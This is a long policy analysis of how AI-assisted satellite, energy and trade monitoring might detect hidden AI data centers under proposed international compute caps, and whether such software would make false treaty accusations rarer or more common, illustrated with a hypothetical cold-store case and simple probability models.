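# AI-assisted monitoring for hidden computing and the risk of false treaty accusations

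## What monitors would look for and how software flags it

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that states and companies may use to train or run advanced AI. The idea comes from researchers who think such systems may become dangerous before anyone has learned to control them and want governments to slow the work by treaty. Computing power is attractive to limit because it is physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips, which inspectors can count, unlike research ideas.

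To enforce a cap, the parties need to know where the chips are. Members would declare their data centers and accept some monitoring there, but a state that meant to cheat would probably do it somewhere else. Each party would therefore have reason to search for covert compute, meaning AI chips or data centers that a state hides from the other parties. Software would do much of the searching, because satellites, customs offices and power grids produce far more data than people can read. Nearly all the buildings in the data would have no link to covert compute, but some of these would still look suspicious. It is unclear whether machine analysis would make false accusations rarer or more common.

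Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a cap on computing into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the cap tightens. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists.

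Some researchers would not center a treaty on the search for hidden data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory onward, since few companies make them and a secret building may be hard to find. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods, such as monitoring devices attached to chips. But they also say states would have to verify that there are no hidden data centers, and they count national intelligence work as one of their six main layers of verification. Chip tracking would reduce the need for searching but not eliminate it, because chips sold before the treaty would already be in circulation.

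### The caps on paper

No binding international compute cap was in force in December 2026. Any such cap would need the agreement of the United States and China, which had so far only held talks. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a few days before the summit, a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which the two governments had discussed in September, was not yet operational.

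The large AI companies have lately been asking instead for limits on what models can do. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Instead of a cap on computing power, he favors blocking models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. States would still need to look for each other's hidden data centers under such rules, because a government can test only the models it knows about, and a hidden data center could train others.

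The caps come mostly from nonprofit researchers. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals, three of which specify thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

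In these proposals, FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic steps in a whole training run, and FLOP per second is how fast a cluster of chips can work. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table's conversions into H100s use that rate, except for the figure of 16.

| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Cluster: banned above | Cluster: licensed or monitored above |
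|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The compute thresholds in the bans on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which changes what monitors would look for. If chips run at half their rated speed, a fairly ordinary level of use, a thousand H100s would reach the lower threshold in a little over three weeks. Reaching the higher one would take something like 100,000 H100s running for seven or eight months. The smaller cluster draws about a megawatt, while the larger is an industrial site on the scale of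 a large factory.

Scher and colleagues propose a still lower limit. They would forbid any concentration of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and they estimate that 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would pass the 10²² FLOP mark in two weeks but need about four years to reach 10²⁴. The limit is so low because the danger comes from many small clusters working together. It is far below the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable, so a treaty with this limit would rely on chip records, informants and inspections for most small sites.

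### Three kinds of software

Monitors would first use national technical means, which are the satellites, signals collection and other sensors that a state operates without the watched state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Software could help with all of these, but "AI" here means at least three different tools that fail in different ways.

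Developers train a classifier on labeled images of known data centers and other buildings. It then scores new images by how closely they resemble the known data centers. Nobody tried to hide most of those data centers, so a disguised one may score low. The classifier may also give a high score to an innocent building that shares their visible features.

An anomaly detector models what is normal for a kind of building, region or trade flow and scores how far each new observation departs from that. Because it needs no examples of violations, it is better suited to catching a form of cheating that nobody has seen before. However, the score doesn't show why an observation is unusual. Wasil and colleagues write that a surge in imports of AI chips, far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, would indicate non-compliance. It might, but a distributor filling its warehouse before new export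 controls took effect would produce the same surge.

A language model does a different job. It reads and summarizes permits, shipping records, company filings and news in many languages, and it can draft the assessment that reaches a minister. It might never raise an alert itself. Its typical errors are adding details that appear in no source and leaving qualifications out of the summary. Both are hard to spot because the text reads just as well with these errors as without them.

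### One building, from photograph to accusation

In a hypothetical case, a satellite belonging to State A photographs a cold store for frozen food in State B. The building is about 2,000 square meters, with a row of what appear to be cooling towers beside it.

Errors can enter during collection, before any model runs. The image may be old, the map may give the wrong owner, or a shadow may make three cooling units look like six. State A's software then scores the image. A high anomaly score would be justified here. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, and they consider an array of towers on a 2,000-square-meter building anomalous. The score correctly indicates that the building is unusual, but it would be an error to read it as the probability that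 the building holds AI chips.

An observation goes to a human analyst if its score is above a threshold. Officials choose the threshold, and the choice is partly political. Lowering it means the system misses fewer real sites but sends more cold stores to the analysts. Our cold store scores above the threshold, so the system issues an alert. The alert means only that an analyst should review the site, though a red pin on a map labeled "possible data center" can easily look like a finding of violation.

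An analyst now reviews the alert and looks for a second source. She obtains electricity data and finds a high, flat load day and night, as a data center would produce. This is weak confirmation, because other kinds of sites also have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list refrigeration-heavy buildings among them, alongside cryptocurrency mines and telephone exchanges. The cold store is a lookalike, an innocent site that gives the same signals as a data center, and it gives both signals because the building has to stay cold. A second source reduces error only to the extent that it would fail for different reasons than the first, so delivery records showing refrigerated trucks would have been more useful than the electricity data. The analyst may also trust the score too much or too little.

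The analyst, or a language model working from her notes, then writes an assessment. The evidence supports describing the cold store as "consistent with a data center", but a careless revision could change this to "probably a data center", which the evidence does not support. The assessment goes to political leaders, who already have opinions about State B and fear being the government that missed the violation. They can wait, ask State B privately, demand a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice) or accuse State B publicly.

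Even a request for access can strengthen a false suspicion. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as a presumed sign of violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. Without that rule, a cheater could simply block inspections. But if the cold store supplies a naval base, State B may refuse for reasons unrelated to AI, and State A could then take the refusal as an admission. Once State A accuses State B publicly, it loses credibility if it withdraws the charge, so this last step is also the hardest to correct. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response open, although much of the harm from false accusations arises after detection.

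### Measuring errors and beliefs

A flagging system's performance is measured partly by its true-positive and false-positive rates. The true-positive rate is the share of real covert sites that the system flags. If ten exist and it flags eight, the rate is 80 percent. In practice, developers have to estimate this rate from known data centers. Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. A single rate for all sizes would have hidden the failure on small sites, which is the most important result. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent sites that the system flags. If it flags 20 out of 1,000 cold stores and hospitals, the rate is 2 percent.

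The base rate is the share of searched sites that are covert computing sites. One hidden data center among 10,000 buildings is a base rate of 0.01 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If inspectors follow up 40 alerts and find two covert sites, precision is 5 percent. People often confuse precision with the true-positive rate, which is the share of violations a system catches. A system that catches 95 percent of violations may still be wrong in most of its alerts, because precision also depends on the base rate, which software developers don't control.

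Two more terms concern the government that receives the alert. Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the start of a violation to a decisive capability. If a hidden cluster could produce such a capability in 60 days, detection, checking and response would all have to happen within that time. This is why Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is early as well as reliable. A worst-case reading treats ambiguous evidence as if its most dangerous explanation were true. For example, an agency that cannot tell a cold store from a data center might brief its government to expect a data center.

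Views differ on how machine analysis affects a government's belief that a site has covert compute. Suppose the evidence, weighed properly, warrants a 5 percent probability, and officials working without the software would have settled on 30 percent. If the software's output brings them down to 10 percent, it has a dampening effect, which means it moves their belief closer to what the evidence warrants. If the output takes them to 60 percent, it has an amplifying effect, which means it moves them toward the worst case. Dampening can also mean raising officials' estimate, when the evidence is strong and they are complacent. Software can push belief too low as well, which leads to missed violations rather than false accusations.

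The warranted probability cannot be measured directly, because it depends on how often states cheat, and there is no record of that for a treaty that does not exist. Even if software improved every judgment, the total number of false accusations could rise, because the software may also bring under suspicion many thousands of buildings that no analyst would otherwise have looked at.

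## Three views of what machine analysis would do to false accusations

A wide search by software might make false accusations rarer, because officials would have to guess less. It might also make them more common, because officials would have more to suspect and might trust the software too much. A third view is that the result depends mostly on what officials are allowed to do when they receive an alert.

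Most of the writers behind these arguments write about decisions to go to war, military operations, nuclear weapons or espionage, not compute. The exceptions are Scher and Thiergart, and Baker, Wasil and their colleagues, who write about verifying limits on AI development. Much of the others' reasoning may carry over because their subjects also involve ambiguous evidence about a rival, but a claim about missile warning doesn't automatically apply to data centers.

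### The case for fewer false accusations

Without software, an intelligence agency has to point its few analysts at the countries and sites it already distrusts. If they find a cold store that supplies a naval base and has too many cooling towers and a flat electricity load, it looks suspicious partly because they have seen very few cold stores. Software could score every cold store in the country. If 200 others have the same towers and load, this one no longer looks odd. A wide search turns up more suspicious buildings, but analysts also learn from it what innocent ones look like.

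Software can apply the same standard to allies and rivals. Analysts in State A might excuse an ally's windowless building but question a similar one in State B, while a classifier with a single threshold would treat the two alike. State A could also run the classifier on its own territory, where the state can check what each building contains, and count how often the classifier mistakenly flags a hospital or a cold store.

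A system that stores the image, the score and the threshold behind every alert would let reviewers check an accusation later. They could see whether State A relied on one old photograph and who changed "consistent with a data center" to "probably a data center".

A search can also lower suspicion by finding nothing. Suppose officials in State A think there is a 30 percent chance that State B has a hidden cluster. Their search, including human follow-up of every alert, would find such a cluster 80 percent of the time, but it finds none. Either State B has a cluster that the search missed (0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06) or it has no cluster (0.70). The chance that a cluster exists is now 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 percent. If the search could find only 40 percent of clusters, finding none would lower the chance to about 20 percent. These estimates apply only if the follow-up clears the innocent alerts, so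 they would not apply to a search that left 40 buildings unexplained.

Among writers on compute, Scher and Thiergart come close to this view. They say verification can give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, and they think strong verification could help bring agreements about, as it has before. But they are writing about verification in general, and they would rather track chips than search for hidden buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many sites. They are also interested in AI systems that both parties trust, which could check sensitive facts about a model without revealing its secrets, though they say this would need favorable developments in the technology. The parties to a compute cap might try something similar by agreeing in advance on the software that searches for data centers.

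The argument that AI could calm rivals comes from work on nuclear crises. In a short policy brief in Erskine's collection *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders exercise "security dilemma sensibility". This means being open to the possibility that a rival is acting out of fear, and that the leaders' own actions helped cause that fear. Software might help by finding patterns in a rival's past and present behavior that analysts overlook.

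In the cold store case, the software might show that State B refuses foreign visits to every building that supplies its navy, including some that obviously contain no chips. The refusal would then be weak evidence of covert compute. Wheeler and Holmes support their argument with thought experiments on the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet officials. Their thought experiments make the effect plausible but can't show how often it would occur. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying too much on data could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders learn to trust each other.

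### A model that counts only missed violations

Better detection might also discourage states from cheating. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others find out. AI could replace some of the experts a weapons program needs, but it also helps monitors read satellite images and trade records. The model is about nuclear weapons, but someone could adapt it to hidden data centers.

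The model uses two index numbers. P measures a state's ability to evade detection, and D measures the international community's ability to detect. Subtracting D from P gives the Relative Advantage Index (RAI), which is negative while the detectors are ahead. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30. The units are arbitrary and only the gap matters. The probability of detecting a secret program is:

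Pr(detection) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) / (1 + e^(κ × RAI + θ))

This is a logistic equation, which produces an S-shaped curve. The slope, κ, determines how sharply the odds respond to the gap, and its standard value is 0.4. The term θ shifts the curve sideways and is zero in the main version. The floor, π₀, keeps the probability at 10 percent or more, because some chance of discovery always remains. With these values, detectors have an 89 percent chance of finding a program when they lead by five points, 55 percent when the two sides are level, and 21 percent when they trail by five. (Elsewhere in the paper the exponent has the opposite sign, which would make programs easier to find as concealment improves. The version above fits the authors' explanation.)

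The gap then changes over ten years. The ability to evade detection grows along a smooth curve toward a ceiling of 120, with an initial doubling time of 36, 25 or 7 months depending on how fast AI advances. Detection improves in occasional jumps, because agencies tend to upgrade after a crisis. Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt 0.05 secret programs a year, or one every 20 years. They calculate the expected number of undetected attempts by multiplying this rate by the chance of evading detection and adding up the results over the decade.

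| Speed of AI progress | Undetected attempts in ten years, ordinary detection upgrades | Undetected attempts in ten years, large early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 36 months | 0.17 | nearly 0 |
| Doubling in 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubling in 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In another version of the model, states attempt more secret programs once detection has fallen far behind. In the fastest scenario, this version produces 1.44 undetected attempts with ordinary upgrades and 0.90 with large ones. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a prediction, and many of its inputs are informed guesses.

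Allison and Herzog's model does not include false positives. It counts only real programs that escape detection, so a monitor that accused every country every year would have a detection probability of 100 percent and a perfect result. Allison and Herzog mention lower false-positive rates as one reason for giving upgraded detectors a steeper slope of 0.6, but the slope affects only the odds of finding real programs. They also conclude that sharper detector specificity would bring little additional benefit. Specificity normally means the share of innocent cases that a test correctly clears, and clearing them does not improve the model's results. Their conclusion is therefore no reason to neglect false alarms in a search for data centers.

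To cover false accusations, the model would need a second sum:

false accusations per year = N × f × a

Here N is the number of innocent sites a state searches each year, f is the false-positive rate, and a is the share of false alerts that end in an accusation. Optimists expect software to reduce f and a. Pessimists expect N to grow faster than f can fall, and a to rise too.

### The case for more false accusations

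When analysts search by hand, a government can suspect only as many sites as they have time to examine. Software removes much of that limit. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer writing about spying, expects AI to make technical collection cheap and to flood intelligence agencies with noise and disinformation. He gives the example of people who throw paper cups on the ground, as happens every day in every city. Nearly all of them are just littering, but occasionally one is an intelligence officer leaving something in the cup for a contact to collect. Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell the difference. If a disguised data center looks like a cold store from above, the same problem applies to satellite images, and a wider search will find more real cold stores that could come under suspicion.

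Mulligan adds that a security service can investigate every cup a suspected officer drops, though not every cup that anyone drops. Focusing on suspects is sensible, but it weakens the argument that software would treat friends and rivals alike. If a search flags 500 sites and a government can follow up only 20, it will probably pick the ones in countries it already distrusts, so the accusations would fall on rivals even if the scores were even-handed.

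He also worries about informants who use AI to invent reports and forge supporting photographs and documents. This matters for a compute cap because small clusters may be hard to find without informants. A forged report about the cold store could look like the independent second source the analyst was hoping for.

A numerical score could also make a weak suspicion look like a measurement. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect that leaders advised by AI systems on whether to go to war will show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Leaders might keep the formal power to decide and still endorse outputs they can neither understand nor check. In her brief for the Australian National University report, Erskine warns that such systems could bring unwarranted certainty into complex judgments and make a particular war seem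 more permissible. The same could happen with treaty accusations, although an accusation is a much smaller step than a war. A minister would probably ask an analyst why she thinks a cold store is a data center, but may not think to ask the same about an "87 percent match".

Language models could add to the problem. Erskine and Miller point out that these models produce probable text and do not seek the truth, so they can make false statements while working as designed. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a guide for commanders from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. If officials ask a language model to explain an anomaly score, it may write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how the score was produced. Sarah Logan, another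 contributor to Erskine's report, notes that English dominates much of the text these models learn from. This would be a handicap when searching another country's building permits and company filings.

A stored record might not settle a dispute either. In the same report, Erskine and Jenny Davis grant that an organization can point to a machine's output when it reviews a decision, but they say even developers have great difficulty explaining how a model produced that output. State A might be able to prove that its software gave the cold store a score of 0.87 but not explain why to State B.

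Fast analysis may also shorten the human part of the process. Erskine and Davis describe how an organization could make deference to the software routine by allowing less time to check each output, until staff see checking as redundant. CSET has a similar concern about commanders who make hasty or under-resourced decisions because they overestimate the software. Neil Renic, also writing for the Australian project, argues that decision-making needs some slack so that people can respond to situations the designers did not foresee. For the analyst with the cold store, slack would mean an afternoon to look for delivery records instead of ten minutes to confirm the alert.

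Governments would also run more than one system. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, and Erskine and Miller think different ones will probably develop their own AI tools and give the president competing assessments. This could multiply suspicion. Suppose five agencies each have a system that flags 2 percent of innocent sites, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags a given innocent site is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10 percent. An official who already suspects State B could cite the one agency that flagged the cold store and ignore the four that did not.

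Someone might also cause errors on purpose. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to Erskine's report, discusses systems that make mistakes because another state has poisoned their data. A third country could do this to set State A against State B. Deeks also thinks that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. If so, the damage from a false accusation would be harder to repair when the error came from software than when it came from an analyst. CSET describes a wider dilemma in which decision makers want AI to reduce uncertainty, but relying on it creates new uncertainty about whether the AI will fail.

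Not all of these writers think the net effect must be bad. Erskine and Miller accept that AI can have stabilizing effects in nuclear matters. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020) questions the common claim that AI will speed up combat and lead to more inadvertent escalation. It says conflicts could instead drag on with ambiguous results, and human decisions in them would matter even more than they do now.

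### The case that it depends on what an alert may trigger

The Brookings argument starts by distinguishing prediction from judgment. Prediction means inferring missing information, which machine learning makes easier. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be, which people still have to do. In the cold store case, software can help estimate the probability that the building contains AI chips, but officials must weigh the harm of a false accusation against that of missing a real cluster.

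Let p be the probability that a site is covert compute, M the harm that a response would prevent if the site is covert compute, and W the harm it would do if the site is innocent. The response is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + M). Taking another satellite photograph does little harm, so if M is 999 times W, p only has to exceed 0.1 percent. For a public accusation, if W is a third of M, p has to exceed 25 percent. An alert that implies a 5 percent probability would therefore justify a new photograph but not an accusation.

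Several writers on military AI reach similar conclusions without using algebra. In his brief for Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala wants to limit what governments do with warning data that AI has helped produce. He is writing about nuclear weapons, where a false warning could contribute to a decision to launch. Yet he would prioritize research on anomaly detection for verifying arms control agreements. The technique is much the same in both cases, but people have more time to check a false alarm from a treaty monitor.

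*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) takes a similar position on nuclear early warning, where American leaders might have less than 20 minutes to respond. Jack Higgins, who wrote it as a policy intern at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wants decision makers to be able to check the AI's conclusions against independent sources and to use the time AI saves for deliberation. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. That would protect against bad training data, but it would help less in the case of the cold store, because every algorithm would be analyzing the same cooling towers.

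CSET recommends that commanders set written limits in advance on when, where and in what context their forces may use decision-support software, and that they keep a record of its failures. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* also recommends restricting the role of AI in decisions to preserve human judgment. Both sets of recommendations concern military use, but a compute treaty might also set limits in advance by listing which responses are open to a state at each level of evidence.

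Such rules could change the number of false accusations even if the software stayed the same. Suppose State A's system produces 50 false alerts in a year. If an alert were enough for an accusation, there could be 50 false accusations. If officials first had to find a second source, and that source wrongly supported the suspicion at one innocent site in ten, five sites would remain. If officials then had to ask State B privately, and it could explain four of the five, one would remain. In the formula above, a would fall from 1 to 0.02, while N and f would not change.

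The result depends heavily on the second source. Electricity data would support the suspicion at almost every cold store, so the first check would rule out very few of them. Real clusters also go through both checks, and if each check wrongly clears 10 percent of the real clusters it examines, 19 percent of those the software found would escape. The private question would also warn State B that State A is watching the site, which could give a real violator time to move the chips.

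Many governments have promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons, and Erskine and Miller recount that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this principle in November 2024. Erskine and Miller support the principle but consider it insufficient, because the human might only approve what the machine produced. A rule meant to restrain accusations could easily be ineffective for the same reason, so it would have to specify what evidence an official needs before signing.

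A government could also abandon its own rules, since it owns the satellites and the software and no other state can make it wait for a second source. The temptation would be strongest when leaders fear missing a cluster far more than making a false accusation. If they believe a miss would be 99 times as harmful, a 1 percent probability that a cluster exists is enough for them to accuse. This leads to much the same behavior as a worst-case reading, even though nobody has misread the evidence. It could happen with or without AI. In that case the main cause of false accusations would be fear of what a hidden cluster could do, and better software would help only if it could bring the probability very close to zero.

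### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. **Can the available data tell a hidden AI data center from an ordinary site?** Optimists need the answer to be yes, at least for sites large enough to matter. If cold stores and covert clusters produce the same images and the same electricity load, more data of the same kind will not separate them, and officials will need inspections, chip records or informants.

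2. **How many false alerts would a wide search produce?** A low false-positive rate can still mean a large number of alerts when software scores every sizable building in a country. If there are more than analysts can check, many sites will stay under suspicion without anyone having cleared them.

3. **Do analysts correct the software or defer to it?** If they catch most of its errors, a false alert will usually end at an analyst's desk. If they tend to accept a high score, human review will add authority to an alert without adding much accuracy.

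4. **Do checks survive when time is short?** Rules about second sources and private questions assume that a government can afford to wait. If leaders think a hidden cluster could produce a decisive capability within weeks, they may skip the steps that would have cleared the cold store.

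## Whether the data can tell a hidden AI data center from an ordinary site

Whether the data can distinguish a hidden AI data center from an ordinary site depends mostly on the site's size. A site that draws 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, usually has outdoor equipment that an analyst can recognize in a satellite image. At 1 megawatt the equipment looks like a hospital's, and at 100 kilowatts the whole cluster fits in a shipping container.

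Even a large site is only partly recognizable. Cooling equipment shows that a building gets rid of a lot of heat, but not what produces it. Monitors would have to distinguish data centers from factories and cold stores, and then AI data centers from those that run websites and store company records. Scher and Thiergart think the first task may be difficult with satellite images and the second is unlikely to be possible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses many Chinese and company-owned sites. Under a compute cap, a state might have no duty to declare data centers that do no AI work, so monitors could mistake these for hidden AI data centers too.

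### What satellite photographs show

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large AI data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building. A cooling tower has a few large fans on top, each up to several meters across, while an air-cooled chiller is a long box with a grid of smaller fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group catalogs AI data centers, lists cooling equipment as one of three features that together distinguish data centers from warehouses and factories. The other two are backup generators, which look like a row of identical boxes along the side of the building, and a substation, where power arrives from the grid.

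None of these features is rare. Hospitals have backup generators, factories have substations and cold stores have cooling. Warehouses are easier to rule out because they have no chillers, and trucks and loading bays line their edges. The features also vary between countries and companies. American substations are usually open yards full of transformers, while Chinese ones are often indoors. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. At the largest sites, backup generators increasingly cover much less than the full load, so counting them can understate a site's size.

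An analyst also needs sharp images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, says that images with 50-centimeter pixels show a data center's main features, but seeing the fans on a chiller takes pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-meter pixels, enough to show a cleared field or a new roof. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over a country the size of Spain would cost at least $7.5 million. A search would probably use coarse images to choose candidates and sharp ones to check them, so it would skip a covert site that looked ordinary in the coarse images.

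Epoch AI also estimates how much power a site uses. Its analysts count the cooling units, count and measure the fans, and enter the results into a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They then calculate:

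IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use. Dividing by the cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies.

Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as twice the model's estimate or as little as half. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The group thinks any given estimate of IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling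 towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

These error ranges apply to size estimates for sites that Epoch AI already knows are data centers. They don't measure how often its analysts would mistake a cold-storage warehouse for a data center, because the analysts rarely start with an unknown building. They usually start with news reports, company announcements, databases or social media posts. When they searched Madison County, Mississippi, they had already read that Amazon had data centers there, and they had pictures of an Amazon site in Indiana for comparison.

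The Federation of American Scientists report also starts from known sites. A trained imagery analyst, who had contributed to Epoch AI's project, studied two of them. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the company Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed a new perimeter and disturbed soil. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and later images suggested that the steel was still only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

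The other site was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which was already running. The analyst identified the main building, three substations, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines. One substation had a planned capacity of 150 megawatts and another looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that the second would supply about as much power. An announcement from the local utility broadly supported this. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a wide range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300. Photographs from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the report says xAI's permits covered only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12.

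In both cases the images worked well for checking a claim. The analyst knew where to look and what would count as a discrepancy. Inspectors would know the same when checking data centers that states declare. Finding an undeclared site is harder. The report says it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centers from scratch, because their buildings can be too generic, and it describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present".

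Old images may help once a building is suspected. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of computer racks. If State A suspects that a finished cold store in State B is really a data center, its analysts could search the archives for a picture taken during construction.

When images can't show whether a site is an AI data center, people may rely on what they already believe. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a large military construction site could hide one. Webster says his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it applies equally to any building in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this site in particular.

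### How the marks fade with size

Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites use equipment that is common on other buildings. The table summarizes what monitors would see at three sizes, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | 100 H100-equivalents (100 kW) |
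|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cooling | Arrays of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Air-cooled chillers | Ordinary packaged air conditioning |
| Where else that cooling appears | Mostly on much larger buildings | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |
| Sites with a similar electricity load | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

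The main evidence that software can recognize sites in the first column is Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found all the data centers above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the four it missed drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and at least one of the smallest was a university cluster. The sample therefore can't have included any data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

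The sample is also small. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a classifier that finds only 90 percent of large data centers would still have a 12 percent chance of finding them all.

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give a false-positive rate, an omission that matters more for false accusations. They acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

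Earlier surveys of solar and wind installations suggest that removing the false positives would take a lot of work. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps these installations from satellite images, describes this as a significant task in any worldwide search. It cites an earlier global map of solar installations that required 550 terabytes of images and a million hours of processor time. Solar panels sit outdoors and look similar everywhere, so data centers would probably be harder to map.

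### Heat

Thermal cameras measure the heat coming off roofs and cooling equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stand out because it stays within a narrow temperature range around the clock, while an office, for example, would cool at night.

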